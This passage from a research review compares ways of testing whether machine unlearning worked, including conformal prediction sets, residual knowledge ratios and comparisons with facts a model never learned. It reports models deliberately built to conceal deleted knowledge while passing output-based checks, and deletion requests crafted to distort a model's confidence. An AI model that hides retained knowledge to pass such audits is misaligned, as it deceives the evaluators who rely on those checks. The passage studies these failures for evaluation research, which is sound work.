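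Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem about unlearned and retrained models that satisfy the ε and δ guarantee from differential privacy. They call disagreement near a photograph "inevitable" even for these models, but the theorem guarantees it only with a probability of at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is about 3 in 100,000 when ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

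The proposed remedy, RURK, finetunes the model on the retain set while raising its loss on altered copies of the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, RURK came closest to retraining on the average of four standard measures. But at the highest noise level, the RURK model misclassified 62% of the altered copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model. If noise doesn't reduce accuracy as much on other photographs, an outsider could add noise to a photograph to find out whether it had been deleted.

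A prediction set for the original photograph does not show how the model classifies noisy copies of it. An evaluator could also build sets for the copies, calibrating on photographs with the same amount of noise.

### Does forgetting a whole group help?

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that residual knowledge is less of a problem when the forget set is a group with shared characteristics. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a model that has unlearned cats in general should treat the altered picture like the original, while a model that has unlearned only one picture may treat the two differently.

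They support this argument with a bound. Suppose that changing an input by ε changes its score by at most Mε, and that any range of scores of width w contains at most a share Lw of the data. If the forget group makes up a share f of the data, its guaranteed miscoverage falls by at most 2LMε/f on altered inputs. For example, if L and M are both 1, f is 5% and ε is 0.01, the guaranteed miscoverage could fall by as much as 0.4, such as from 0.8 to 0.4.

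The intuition is plausible, but the bound offers little reassurance for neural networks, because adversarial examples suggest that M may be very large. Hsu and colleagues' ratio is also hard to use when the forget group is an entire class, because a model retrained without that class never predicts it, so the denominator is zero.

### Testing without a retrained model

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied how much an evaluator can establish without models that never trained on the forget set. They taught invented facts to nine small language models and applied several unlearning methods. They also retrained each model without the facts to be forgotten to check their test results.

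Their main test compares a model's loss on reworded versions of the deleted facts with its loss on similar invented facts that it never learned. It measures both losses relative to those of the base model, which had learned neither group. If the relative losses are clearly lower for the deleted facts, the model still retains some information about them. This resembles a conformal p-value, with the facts the model never learned as the calibration set. The test rejected the model that had unlearned nothing in all 45 runs and accepted the retrained model in 44.

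Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training. On reworded versions of the deleted facts, however, their loss was on average 2.82 below the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung based the tolerance for this comparison on the differences between independently retrained models. The residual knowledge ratio has no such allowance. They also tried stricter criteria with fixed limits, but the retrained model met all the criteria in only one of the 45 runs, so they concluded that the limits were flawed.

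How much a model should forget depends on what can be inferred from the retained data. Suppose a model has to forget that an invented woman lives in Paris. If no other training data are relevant, a model retrained without that fact would predict her city no better than any other fact it was never trained on. But if the retained data include a description of her daily walk past the Eiffel Tower, the retrained model could infer the answer. An evaluator without a retrained model might get the same measurements in both cases, although the right amount of forgetting differs.

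Yang and Yeung turn this into a theorem about choosing among several unlearned models. The evaluator sees each model's loss on the deleted facts, a measure of its side effects, and the original model's losses on facts it never learned. They prove that a rule based on these observations can always choose an adequately unlearned model if and only if the observations determine the retrained model's loss on the deleted facts. This condition is necessary because if two situations had the same observations but different retrained losses, the rule would make the same choice in both and be wrong in at least one.

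The theorem assumes that no model is adequate for two different targets and that, among the models that have forgotten enough, the one with the fewest side effects is close to the retrained model. Yang and Yeung call both assumptions strong.

In TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, the retained data reveal answers to the deleted questions. A model retrained without the deleted questions therefore had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on them, while its loss on comparable new questions was about 8. The test rejected every unlearned model because it required far more forgetting than retraining would produce.

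Conformal tests, like all tests that use only a model's outputs, can miss knowledge that a model conceals. Yang and Yeung built models that concealed the deleted knowledge, and some passed every output-based check. They conclude that such checks cannot certify removal, because a model can answer any finite set of questions like a retrained model and still hold the knowledge. Someone with access to the weights could find out more, for example by training the model briefly to see how quickly the facts return. Output-based checks are still useful for ordinary unlearning methods, which are not designed to hide knowledge.

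### Deletion requests that distort uncertainty

Deleting some examples can also change a model's uncertainty about others. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, found that malicious deletion requests can distort a model's confidence in chosen predictions without changing the predicted labels, so a check of accuracy alone would miss the damage. On CIFAR-10, malicious deletions raised the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100. On ImageNet-100, malicious deletions raised it from 0.139 to 0.353, and random deletions raised it to 0.191.

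Qian and colleagues report that deletion requests meant to lower a model's confidence also disrupted its conformal prediction sets. They tested this on medical images of skin, using one minus the label's probability, the adaptive score and the regularised adaptive score. Recalibration can restore average coverage over all patients, but a patient targeted by an attacker may still get an uninformative set. A larger set for a deleted photograph therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten it, since other people's deletion requests could also have enlarged the set.

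### The tests side by side

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction set | One model's outputs and a calibration set | Whether the true label is still plausible to the model | Memory of an image after further training has pushed its label out of the set |
| Conformal p-value for low scores | One model's outputs and a calibration set | Whether an image fits its label better than most unseen images do | Memorised images with ordinary scores, and overshooting |
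| Per-example likelihood ratio | Many models that unlearned the image and many that never saw it | Whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on the image | Traces that do not affect the true label's probability |
| Residual knowledge ratio | A retrained model and altered copies of the image | Whether the unlearned model recognises the copies more often than the retrained one | Images whose copies the retrained model never recognises |
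| Comparison with facts never learned | The base model and similar facts that it never learned | Whether the model still finds the deleted facts easier than unknown ones | Knowledge that the model conceals |
| Calibration error before and after deletion | Labelled test images | Whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy | Memory of the deleted data, and damage confined to a few inputs |
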